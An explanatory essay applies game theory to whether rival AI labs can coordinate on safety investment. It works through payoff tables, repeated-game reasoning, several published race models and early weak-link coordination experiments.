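# Can rival AI labs coordinate on safety? Evidence from coordination games

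## Whether rival labs face a dilemma or a coordination game

Frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop the most capable AI models. Each makes some safety investment, meaning the money, computing power, staff and time it devotes to reducing the risk that its models do serious harm. Time is often the hardest of these to spare, because two more months of testing delays a release by two months while rivals keep moving. Every lab therefore has a reason to skimp on safety, but also a reason to want its rivals not to, since a disaster at one careless lab could bring regulation, public anger or physical harm down on all of them.

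Whether rival labs can coordinate on safety depends heavily on which of two games they are playing. In game theory, a game is a situation in which the result of each player's decision depends on what the others decide. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a coordination game, each player's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Such a game has more than one Nash equilibrium, which is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own. A prisoner's dilemma played once has just one, in which everybody defects.

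The stag hunt is the coordination game that comes up most often in arguments about AI. Boris Babic and Brian Wong, in a 2026 opinion piece for Fortune, trace it to a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau in which hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, while any one of them can catch a rabbit alone. Everyone hunting the stag and everyone chasing rabbits are both equilibria. All the hunters prefer the stag, but one who waits for it while the others chase rabbits goes hungry.

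The choice of model affects which remedies could work. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lab still gains by cutting safety even when it is certain its rival will invest in it, so reassurance doesn't help and someone has to change the payoffs, for example through fines or liability. In a stag hunt, a lab that trusts its rival to invest in safety wants to do the same, so promises, track records and inspections can help even without penalties.

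### Two labs and four levels of risk

An invented example illustrates the difference. Two labs share a market worth 100, and each chooses whether to invest in safety or cut it. If both invest, there is no disaster and each gets 50. If either cuts, a disaster is possible, and it would leave both with nothing. If no disaster happens, a lab that cuts alone pulls ahead and gets 80, leaving 20 for the other. If both cut and no disaster happens, neither pulls ahead and each gets 50.

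Suppose the risk of disaster is 0.2 when one lab cuts and 0.6 when both do. The lone cutter expects 80 × 0.8 = 64, the lone investor expects 20 × 0.8 = 16, and two cutters expect 50 × 0.4 = 20 each. Lab A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Lab B invests | Lab B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A invests** | 50, 50 | 16, 64 |
| **Lab A cuts** | 64, 16 | 20, 20 |

If B invests, A gets 64 by cutting and 50 by investing. If B cuts, A gets 20 by cutting and 16 by investing. A does better by cutting whatever B does, so cutting is A's dominant strategy. The same is true for B, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma in which both labs cut and get 20 each, although each would get 50 if both invested.

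Now raise the risk from a single careless lab to 0.4 and leave the other risk at 0.6. The lone cutter expects 80 × 0.6 = 48 and the lone investor 20 × 0.6 = 12, while two cutters still expect 20 each:

| | Lab B invests | Lab B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A invests** | 50, 50 | 12, 48 |
| **Lab A cuts** | 48, 12 | 20, 20 |

Each player now does best by matching its rival. Investing yields 50 rather than 48 if the rival invests, and cutting yields 20 rather than 12 if the rival cuts. The game has become a stag hunt with two equilibria, mutual investment and mutual cutting. Mutual investment is the efficient one because it gives every player the most.

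Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B investing. Investing is A's best choice if 50*p* + 12(1 − *p*) is at least 48*p* + 20(1 − *p*), which simplifies to 2*p* ≥ 8(1 − *p*), or *p* ≥ 0.8. The belief threshold is therefore 0.8. A lab that thinks its rival is 75% likely to invest should cut, even though it would prefer that both invest.

In a symmetric two-by-two game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action has the higher average payoff against a rival equally likely to choose either action. Here investing averages (50 + 12)/2 = 31 and cutting averages (48 + 20)/2 = 34, so mutual cutting is risk-dominant. Mutual investing is also an equilibrium and is better for both labs, but a lab with no idea what its rival will do should not aim for it.

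With risks of 0.6 and 0.8, mutual investment becomes risk-dominant as well as efficient. A lone cutter now expects 32, a lone investor 8, and two cutters 10 each. Investing is best when 50*p* + 8(1 − *p*) ≥ 32*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which gives a threshold of only 0.1. Against a rival equally likely to invest or cut, investing averages 29 and cutting 21. With risks of 0.7 and 0.9, there is no coordination problem because investing dominates, yielding 50 rather than 24 if the rival invests and 6 rather than 5 if it cuts.

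The danger of an all-out race was 0.6 in both tables. The dilemma became a stag hunt because the risk from one lab cutting safety alone was higher. With these payoffs, investing is the best reply to investing once that risk passes 0.375, because 80 × (1 − 0.375) = 50. So two people can agree that a race would be terrible for everybody and still reasonably disagree about which game the labs are in. Whether the bad equilibrium, in which both labs cut, exists depends on how much risk a lab adds by cutting after its rival has cut. Cutting raises its market share from 20 to 50, which is worth doing unless it reduces the chance of escaping disaster by more than 60%. In the last case that chance falls by two-thirds, from 0.3 to 0.1, so the lab does better by investing.

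(These risks are high because the example counts disaster as merely earning nothing. A lab that regards disaster as far worse than zero profit would cross from one game into the other at a much lower risk.)

### What repetition changes

Labs make this choice repeatedly. They release models several times a year and can react to each other, which matters even when a single round is a true dilemma.

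Suppose the game in the first table is repeated, and each lab values the next round half as much as the present one. A lab could invest until its rival cuts, then cut forever. Against a rival with this strategy, a lab that also follows it gets 50 + 25 + 12.5 and so on, which sums to 100. A lab that always cuts gets 64 in the first round and the mutual-cutting payoff in every later round, for a total of 64 + 20 = 84. Against a rival that always cuts, a lab that invests conditionally gets 16 + 20 = 36, while one that always cuts gets 40. Each lab does better by matching its rival's strategy, so the choice between these two strategies is a stag hunt, with a belief threshold of 0.2.

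The threat of future punishment has made cooperation stable. It hasn't made cooperation certain, because two labs that expect each other to cut forever are also in equilibrium. And the effect needs patience: if the next round counts for less than about 0.32 of the present one, grabbing the 64 is worth it and the dilemma returns. (The arithmetic assumes that a disaster costs only one round's profit. If it ended the game for good, cutting would look worse still.)

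In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Ali Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development meets none of the conditions that the standard theorems on repeated games require: sufficiently patient players, endless repetition and perfectly observable actions. The point about observation seems the strongest, since much safety work happens out of rivals' sight.

A rival can see when a lab releases a model, but it cannot easily see which tests the lab skipped. Repeated play can also strengthen the incentive to compete, as it did in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which modeled the United States and China for the research organization RAND. Conditions for cooperation appeared in that model only when Root added cumulative existential risk. For companies, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that racing,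 restraint or both can be stable, depending on the disaster risk, the speed of safety progress and the payoffs.

### Two earlier accounts of the race

The best-known formal model of an AI race has no good equilibrium that players could reach by trusting each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) models *n* teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to everybody, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a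 rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, each team weighs a better chance of winning against a higher risk of disaster. If a team reduces its safety *s* by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. But the risk of disaster also rises by the same amount in the 1/*n* of cases that the team would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. Each team therefore chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that number exceeds 1. With two teams and both μ and *e* equal to 1, each team chooses *s* = 0.5 and the risk of disaster is one half. With five teams, it is four fifths. Halving the enmity in the two-team example removes the risk entirely. In this model, more information can increase the risk. If the two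 teams in the original example learn their own capabilities, or everyone's, it rises from one half to two thirds.

Each setting of these numbers gives one symmetric equilibrium. Even if two teams trusted each other to be perfectly safe, each would still want to cut safety slightly, because a small cut gives it a real chance of winning and adds little danger. A disaster that hurts everyone equally is therefore not enough alone to produce a stag hunt. Besides merging teams and reducing enmity, Armstrong and colleagues suggest agreements that would let teams move away from the equilibrium.

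Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all three then at OpenAI, used a broader framework in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that covers both the dilemma and the coordination game. A company cooperates, in their sense, if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, even if it competes on everything else. A standard definition of a collective action problem requires that each player gain by defecting regardless of what the others do. Theirs requires only that each player gain by defecting given what it expects the others to do, so it includes a stag hunt in which the players expect each other to defect.

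They write the four payoffs as *a* (both cooperate), *b* (cooperating alone), *c* (defecting alone) and *d* (both defect). Cooperation is rational if *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* exceeds *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*. In a stag hunt, that rearranges into a general formula for the belief threshold: (*d* − *b*) / ((*a* − *c*) + (*d* − *b*)). Five things then make cooperation likelier:

- more trust that the other will cooperate (a higher *p*)
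- a larger shared gain from mutual cooperation (a higher *a*)
- less exposure when cooperation goes unreciprocated (a higher *b*)
- less advantage from exploiting a cooperator (a lower *c*)
- a worse outcome from mutual defection (a lower *d*)

Consumers, regulators and courts can change these numbers. Askell and colleagues think this is the most plausible reason why drug companies, which also gain from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. They add that a stag hunt is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, because any change that solves the dilemma also solves the stag hunt, but not the reverse. In a footnote, they note that a repeated dilemma may have payoffs more like a stag hunt's. They also warn that very rapid AI progress could make the real situation more like a game played once, and that companies may not be able to tell whether a rival is keeping an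 agreement.

### The dispute over the label

Journalists still mostly describe a dilemma. When employees of leading AI companies petitioned in July 2026 for an internationally coordinated way to slow development, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* said the world may be safer if everyone slows down together, but any lab that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits both of the tables above, since the lone investor does badly in each (16 in one, 12 in the other). The two games differ in whether a lab that is sure its rivals will slow would still race.

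Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* (September 2026) that the companies see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. But a need for assurance characterizes a stag hunt. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, a lab assured that its rival will slow down gains by exploiting it, unless the assurance comes with penalties that bind both sides.

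Several writers reject the prisoner's dilemma label outright. Most of them write about the United States and China, and their arguments apply only partly to companies, because a company does not expect to conquer its rivals and has a government that could enforce a deal. The simplest version of the argument mentions both countries and companies. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher who goes by ikaxas, sets the payoff at zero if neither side builds superintelligence. Winning with a controllable AI is worth *W*, losing to one costs *W*, and losing control of the AI costs both sides *D*. If both build, each has an even chance of winning. The risk of losing control is the same whether one side builds or both do.

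Building alone then has a positive expected value only if the risk of losing control is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if doom is nine times as bad, and to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad.

Above the crossover, an agreement is feasible only in the weak sense that it is an equilibrium. Just past the crossover, the game is a stag hunt, and almost nobody should expect it to end in mutual restraint. In the same model, with doom nine times as bad as winning is good, a side must be about 90% sure of the other's restraint for its own to be worthwhile when the risk is 11%, and about 44% sure when the risk is 20%.

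Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion about states in *The Manhattan Trap*, where they call the situation a "trust dilemma", another term for a stag hunt. They argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring decisive military power must also think that a race risks war, loss of control and the end of liberal democracy at home. They expect that as the gap between the good and bad equilibria widens, each state needs less confidence that the other will cooperate, so even imperfect verification could sustain a treaty. This is right if the other payoffs stay the same, but a larger prize for winning the race can cancel the effect.

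### Prizes and perceptions

Suppose the two-lab example is winner-take-all, so that a lab that cuts safety alone takes the whole 100 and the investor gets nothing. If the risk is 0.4 when one lab cuts and 0.6 when both do, cutting alone now pays 60, which beats 50, and the stag hunt turns back into a dilemma. If the risks are 0.6 and 0.8, the stag hunt survives and its two equilibria still pay 50 and 10, but the belief threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

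People who defend the race tend to assume a prize of this kind. The LessWrong post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argued in 2024 that being months behind could mean being left behind permanently, which would make any arms control equilibrium extremely unstable. It also quotes the commentator Hunter Ash, who argues that a country can build a nuclear bomb without using it, but that on safety advocates' own view, building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it, so the loser has no chance to retaliate.

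In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute how much winning the race is worth. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans across all cognitive tasks.) They start from the dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind, in which each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, and a lone racer gets 4 while the other side gets 0. They cut the payoff from mutual racing to 1 because of the catastrophic risks, and the lone racer's payoff to 3 because a lead may be too small, or too easy to steal or sabotage, to let the leader dominate. They conclude that racing is no longer dominant. But on those numbers it is still weakly dominant, since a racer does exactly as well as an abstainer if the other side holds back and better if it doesn't. The belief threshold is therefore 1, and the slightest doubt about the rival favors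 racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum caution that only the ordering of the numbers matters, and they look to deterrence and cooperation to make the rival less likely to race.

In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) questions whether the competitors have understood their own interests. Grace pictures cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies can, without knowing whether each horse holds treasure or soldiers. It is a fair point that competitors' decision to race does not show that racing is in their interest, but firms can also race while understanding the risks. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a critical market size above which firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value.

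Labs also have to agree about the danger, and know that they agree. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), another RAND study, finds that cooperation between two countries becomes more stable when the perceived costs of AGI exceed the advantage of being first. Its model assumes that both countries have the same information and perceive the same risks, which may not be true of rival labs. Suppose the true risks in the two-lab example are 0.4 and 0.6, but Lab B believes they are half that. B then expects 64 from cutting alone, 16 from investing alone and 35 if both cut, so cutting is its better choice whatever A does. Lab A sees the risks correctly and would invest if it expected B to, but since B will cut, A does better to cut too. A needs to be at least 80% sure that B will invest, so a one-in-four chance that B is this optimistic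 is enough to make A cut.

There is little public evidence of what lab leaders believe. According to the LessWrong post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the probability of AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said only that it is "not zero" and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that it is probably not negligible. At a risk of 10%, the post's model gives a belief threshold of 1 if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, and of about 0.09 if it is 99 times as bad. A reader replied that this ratio may be lower than it looks for the individuals in charge, who might hope that superintelligence will save them from dying of old age. Two chief executives who agree on a 10% risk could therefore face different games if they weigh doom against winning differently.

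## A 2026 model in which racing and restraint can both be stable

The two-lab example gives each lab a single choice and fixes the risks in advance. Real labs speed up and slow down as they watch each other, and the danger presumably depends on how far their models' capabilities are ahead of safety work. The economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model both in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, released in September 2026, the month Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for "pacing" the frontier. Pacing means advancing capabilities only as fast as safety advances, and racing means going as fast as possible.

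### How the model works

At every moment, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is its past speed added up over time. Safety, which stands for things like the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1 that neither firm controls.

Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is ahead of safety. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster strikes, can jump as soon as that firm crosses the safety line and can keep rising as the gap grows. (A hazard of 0.1 a year means roughly a 10% chance of disaster over the next year.) The trailing firm adds no danger. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

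Until then, a firm earns profit at the rate exp(α × its own capability − β × its rival's capability). Racing makes a firm's profit grow at rate α, and its rival's racing shrinks it at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits grow at rate α − β when both race. The firms discount future profits at a rate *r*, which must exceed α − β because endless growth would otherwise have infinite value.

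Most of the analysis compares two plans. Under the racing plan, both firms run at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing plan, firms that are tied and on the safety line move exactly as fast as safety does and face no risk. A firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to wait or press on. The question is whether each plan is a Markov perfect equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the firms' choices depend only on the current positions of the two firms and safety, and each firm's plan is a best reply to the other's from every position, including those the firms never expected to reach.

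### The three regions

The answer depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would give a race starting from the safety line the same value as the actual race. If the hazard jumps to a constant level once the leader crosses the line, the effective hazard is that level. If the hazard keeps rising, the effective hazard is an average over the whole race that gives the most weight to the early part, because the firms discount later profits and may not survive to earn them.

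Theorem 1 of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* then divides the possibilities as follows:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and in no Markov perfect equilibrium do firms tied on the safety line pace forever.
- If it lies between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

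With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table shows each firm's payoff per unit of current profit at a discount rate of 3, when the firms start tied on the safety line.

| Effective hazard | Both race forever | Both pace forever | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing only |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | Pacing only |

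The lower cutoff comes from comparing the two payoff columns. If both firms pace, their profits grow at *g*(α − β) with no risk, which is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.4. If both race, their profits grow at α − β but they bear the hazard, which is worth 1/(3 − 1 + hazard). Racing adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5 to the growth rate, so both firms do better by racing whenever the hazard is less than 0.5. At a hazard of 0.3, the firms have no coordination problem because both prefer the race, even though a race with a constant hazard eventually ends in disaster. The public may well prefer that they pace, but helping the firms trust each other would not lead them to do so. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and they note that firms that cared about the wider harm would find it easier to pace.

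The upper cutoff comes from a leader's best response to a rival that always races. When both firms slow down, each gives up growth in its own capability but loses profits to its rival more slowly. A firm that slows alone doesn't get that benefit, so it gives up growth at the full rate of (1 − *g*)α = 1 and will do so only to avoid a hazard greater than 1.

The region where both plans are equilibria therefore has a width of (1 − *g*)β, and it is widest where a rival's progress hurts most. In an invented example in calendar time, a firm that raced while its rival stood still would double its profit every year (α = 0.7), and a rival's racing would nearly halve it (β = 0.6). With *g* = 0.5, both plans are equilibria for every hazard from 0.05 to 0.35 a year. Two people with very different views of AI risk could both place the industry in that range.

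Theorem 1 shows which equilibria exist but not which one the firms will play. At a hazard of 0.7, the firms may race even though both would rather pace.

If the firms can base their plans on the whole history of play, Fudenberg and Koh can show that racing is the sole outcome at low risk only when the firms discount the future heavily enough. In the example, the discount rate and the hazard would have to sum to more than 5, but at a hazard of 0.3 they sum to 3.3. Permanent pacing is still impossible in this low-risk region, but partial restraint might not be. The "pacing only" region rules out a plan of racing from every position, but not every race. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the rival still sets the frontier.

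Even in a region where pacing is an equilibrium, firms following the pacing plan race forever if they start too far past the safety line. Waiting for safety to catch up would mean months or years of lost growth, under a hazard that continues during the pause. In the calendar example, with a discount rate of 15% and a constant hazard of 0.1 a year, two tied firms would pause for up to about three years and three months. If the hazard were 0.06, they would pause for at most 11 months.

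### Slowing down alone

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives an example of how a race can sustain itself even when both firms would prefer to pace. The effective hazard is 0.9, and the other values are the same as in the table. One firm is on the safety line and its rival is 0.1 behind. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader has to race again, having avoided risk for a short time but lost its head start. Slowing down is then worth 0.3396 per unit of the leader's initial profit, while racing from the start is worth 0.3448, so the leader races.

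That is a loss of only 1.5%. If the rival paced after catching up, the same slowdown would be worth about 0.370. By the paper's formulas, a leader would therefore do better to slow down than to race forever if it saw at least a 17% chance that the rival would pace. The required chance rises quickly with the size of the lead, reaching 48% for a lead of 0.2. Beyond a lead of about 0.29, racing is better than slowing down immediately, even if the rival is certain to reciprocate. A firm that is far ahead has the most to lose by slowing down first. Its rival cannot help by slowing down at the same time, because the leader would then wait longer for it to catch up.

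### What favors pacing

In the model, an increase in risk, the speed of safety progress or patience can only widen the range of conditions in which pacing is an equilibrium and narrow the range in which racing is one.

Higher risk lowers the value of a race without changing the value of safe pacing. Patience matters only if the hazard grows during the race, because a patient firm gives more weight to the later, more dangerous years. The discount rate does not appear in the cutoffs because it cancels out when the hazard is constant.

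Faster safety progress makes a race less dangerous, because the frontier pulls away from safety more slowly. It also makes pacing more attractive, because firms that keep to the speed of safety can grow faster. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the second effect is at least as strong as the first. With a constant hazard of 0.3, α = 2 and β = 1, racing is the only equilibrium plan at *g* = 0.5. At *g* = 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and both plans are equilibria. At *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and only pacing is an equilibrium.

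But if the hazard starts at zero on the safety line and rises in proportion to the gap, even very fast safety progress may not end the race. As *g* approaches 1, the gain from racing shrinks toward zero, but so does the hazard, because the racers barely get ahead of safety. With the same α and β and a discount rate of 3, racing remains an equilibrium at any *g* below 1 as long as the hazard rises by less than 4 for each unit of gap. So whether faster safety research can end a race depends on how sharply the hazard rises as labs cross the safety line.

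### When rivals cannot see internal progress

In the model so far, each firm sees its rival's capability at every moment. Two firms that are exactly level on the safety line therefore risk nothing by trying to pace, because if one races, the other immediately does too, and they end up in the same race they would have had anyway. No further punishment is needed to sustain pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that, for hazards that never exceed the upper cutoff, pacing until one firm departs and then racing forever works whenever firms do at least as well by pacing as by racing.

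In practice, labs have internal models that their rivals know little about. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* represents this with a fixed lag, *L*. A new model earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only after that lag. A firm that starts racing in secret therefore gains a lead of *L*(1 − *g*) before its rival notices. The rival then races too, but it can't exceed full speed, so it never closes the gap. The firm that cheated keeps earning extra profits until a disaster occurs.

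How much the lag matters depends on the level of risk. At low risk, no lag is short enough to sustain pacing, because the firms would rather race anyway. At high risk, the firms can sustain pacing at any lag. Racing alone is then so dangerous that it would leave a firm worse off even if its rival never reacted, so both firms can pace regardless of what they observe. At intermediate risk, the firms can sustain pacing only up to a maximum lag, provided that the hazard levels off below the upper cutoff. Racing is an equilibrium at every lag and every level of risk.

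With a constant hazard of 0.7 and the numbers used above, the longest workable lag is about 0.2, but the prospects for restraint worsen well before the lag gets that long. The next table applies the paper's formulas to a firm that must choose between racing from the start and pacing until it sees its rival depart. Each firm gets 0.400 if both pace and 0.370 if both race. The last column gives the belief threshold for pacing.

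| Lag | Racing against a pacer | Pacing against a racer | Belief threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.379 | 0.353 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.387 | 0.339 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.406 | 0.310 | No belief is enough |

At a lag of 0.1, pacing is still an equilibrium and better for both firms, but racing has become risk-dominant, meaning that a firm does better by racing if it considers its rival equally likely to pace or race. Secrecy thus turns a situation in which trust hardly matters into a stag hunt, and then into a prisoner's dilemma. Theorems about whether a pacing equilibrium exists reflect only the second change, because pacing remains an equilibrium until then.

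The example in which profits double and the discount rate is 15% allows a lag of about 18 months if the hazard is 0.1 a year, and about four months if the hazard is 0.06, just above the lower cutoff.

Fudenberg and Koh infer that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment. They suggest that an outside evaluator embedded in the labs, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), could shorten or eliminate the lag. The inference follows from the model, but it assumes that the evaluator's findings reach the rival quickly and that the rival believes them. The model also treats undeployed systems as harmless, yet the METR report that Fudenberg and Koh cite on the gap between internal and public models assesses the risks from AI agents that labs deploy internally. If hidden models are also dangerous, secret racing is more dangerous for everyone and less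 attractive to a firm that understands this.

### More labs, and safety that labs must pay for

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes that both firms know the hazard and agree on it. If they disagreed, one optimist would be enough to make both race, as in the two-lab example. A firm that believes the hazard is 0.3 will race, and a rival that believes it is 0.7 will then race too. Real labs are also uncertain about where the danger begins, which is a different problem from disagreeing about its size.

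Two other assumptions are that there are only two firms and that safety advances by itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allows more than two firms. In its model, each lab devotes a fixed share of its computing power to capability research during a "takeoff", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake. If no catastrophe occurs, labs that finish the takeoff earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

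In Gan's model, three racing labs use 50% of their computing power for research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. A common rule that maximized their joint payoff would cut the research share to 0.06%, lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and lower the risk to 6%. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest so that three labs choose 50%. Halving that strength lowers the share to 8%, and doubling it raises the share to 95%, so the absolute numbers are weak evidence.

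When racing, each of the three labs counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds but gets the full benefit of its better odds of winning the prize. A racing lab therefore accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough.

With two labs, the research share is 11% and the risk is 53%, but with four or five, the share reaches its ceiling of 95% and the risk rises to 81%. These figures are for a case in which adding labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research share. If each additional lab brings its own hazard, labs may do less research as their number grows, though total risk still rises in the cases that Gan calculates. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.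 Both results suggest that a two-firm model overstates the prospects for restraint, although neither tests a pacing agreement among several firms that can react to each other.

In Gan's model, labs cannot react to each other. Each chooses a constant research share, and a pledge to keep to the share under the common rule would fail because every lab would gain by breaking it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restraint can be an equilibrium because if one firm races, its rival soon does too. Which model real labs resemble more depends on how quickly they can detect and respond to a rival's acceleration.

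The models also differ on what happens when one lab slows down first. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, an account of the paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, one firm's credible commitment to caution should lead its competitors to slow down too, and sometimes everyone gains. Gan finds a weaker response. If one of the three labs drops to the common rule's research share, the others cut theirs from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this drop is 27% of the reduction from binding all three. If the first lab makes a smaller cut, its rivals may slow down or speed up, depending on how large the prize is relative to what else the labs have at stake.

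In both papers, safety depends at least partly on what labs spend on it. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, resources spent on safety can't be spent on speed. In Gan's, labs spend 5% of their computing power on safety, and half of what they learn about safety at that level would come without that spending. Requiring them to spend 25% lowers the racing risk from 75% to 53.6%. The labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%, which keeps the risk from falling further. Adding a common rule on speed to the same safety spending would lower the risk to 4.1%. Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, because it provides for safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed.

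In Gan's model, if every lab immediately published its capability findings, that would work better than an embedded evaluator. No lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals, who aren't in the model.

### When stopping is permanent

*Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper from July (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that race until they stop and can never restart. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, and both know that both are rational, the frontier stops advancing at or before a definite point in every equilibrium. The argument works backward from that point, where a firm would stop if its rival already had, so either firm can end the race by stopping first. A footnote extends this result to any number of firms, which makes the two-firm assumption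 somewhat less worrying, but only when firms observe each other perfectly.

Slow detection can make endless racing an equilibrium here too, but the larger difference comes from each firm's doubt about whether its rival is rational or a type that never stops. When trust in the other's rationality is low, every equilibrium is a race to certain disaster. With intermediate trust, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. With high trust, endless racing between two rational firms becomes unlikely, and its probability falls with the square of the odds that a firm is rational.

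More transparency can make restraint harder in this setting. If news of a stop travels fast, a firm loses little by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, and if both wait, neither stops. In one numerical example, each firm believes there is about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, which is enough to matter because the danger is so severe. Cutting the average detection delay below about 2.3 units of time eliminates the equilibrium in which both stop together, and restraint becomes possible again only when the delay is below about 0.56. The pacing model doesn't have this problem, because its firms can resume at any time and neither doubts that the other is rational. Labs may therefore find it easier to start with a revocable promise to slow down than with a permanent halt, provided that rivals can see when a lab revokes its promise.

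Fudenberg and Koh also consider a danger that remains after everyone has stopped. In that case, the firms are restrained by how fast the risk is growing, so a severe but constant risk does not restrain them. Raising the risk by the same amount at every level of capability would prolong the race, because firms that already expect disaster have little left to protect.

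## Weak-link experiments on group size and strategic uncertainty

A model can show that restraint and racing are both stable without predicting which one labs will reach. Since about 1990, economists have run experiments on how people end up in good or bad equilibria, mostly with students playing for small sums. The players all know the rules and the payoffs, but they don't know what the others will do. Economists call this strategic uncertainty.

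The best-known of these experiments use a weak-link game, in which everyone's benefit depends on the lowest effort in the group. If one careless lab can cause a disaster for all of them, frontier labs are in a similar game, with safety investment as the effort.

### The 1990 experiment

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, put 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University in a group and asked each to choose an effort from 1 to 7. They allowed no communication, and after each round they normally announced only the lowest choice. The same group played ten rounds. A player's payoff in each round was $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times the player's own effort, plus $0.60. Some examples:

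| Player's own effort | Group's lowest effort is 7 | Group's lowest effort is 4 | Group's lowest effort is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | $1.30 | $0.70 | $0.10 |
| 4 | – | $1.00 | $0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | $0.70 |

Each step of effort costs the player 10 cents and brings everyone 20 cents if the whole group takes it. The best reply is always to match the lowest effort among the others. For example, a player who chooses 1 when all the others choose 7 gets 70 cents instead of $1.30. The game therefore has seven equilibria, one for each effort level from 1 to 7, and every player prefers the one at 7.

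In the first round, 31% of the players chose an effort level of 7 and only 2% chose 1, according to *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games* (Crawford 1997). *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford 1991) reports that 72% of the players had reached 1 within ten rounds. By the last round, 1 was the most common choice in every group. A group that stays at 1 earns little more than half of what it could.

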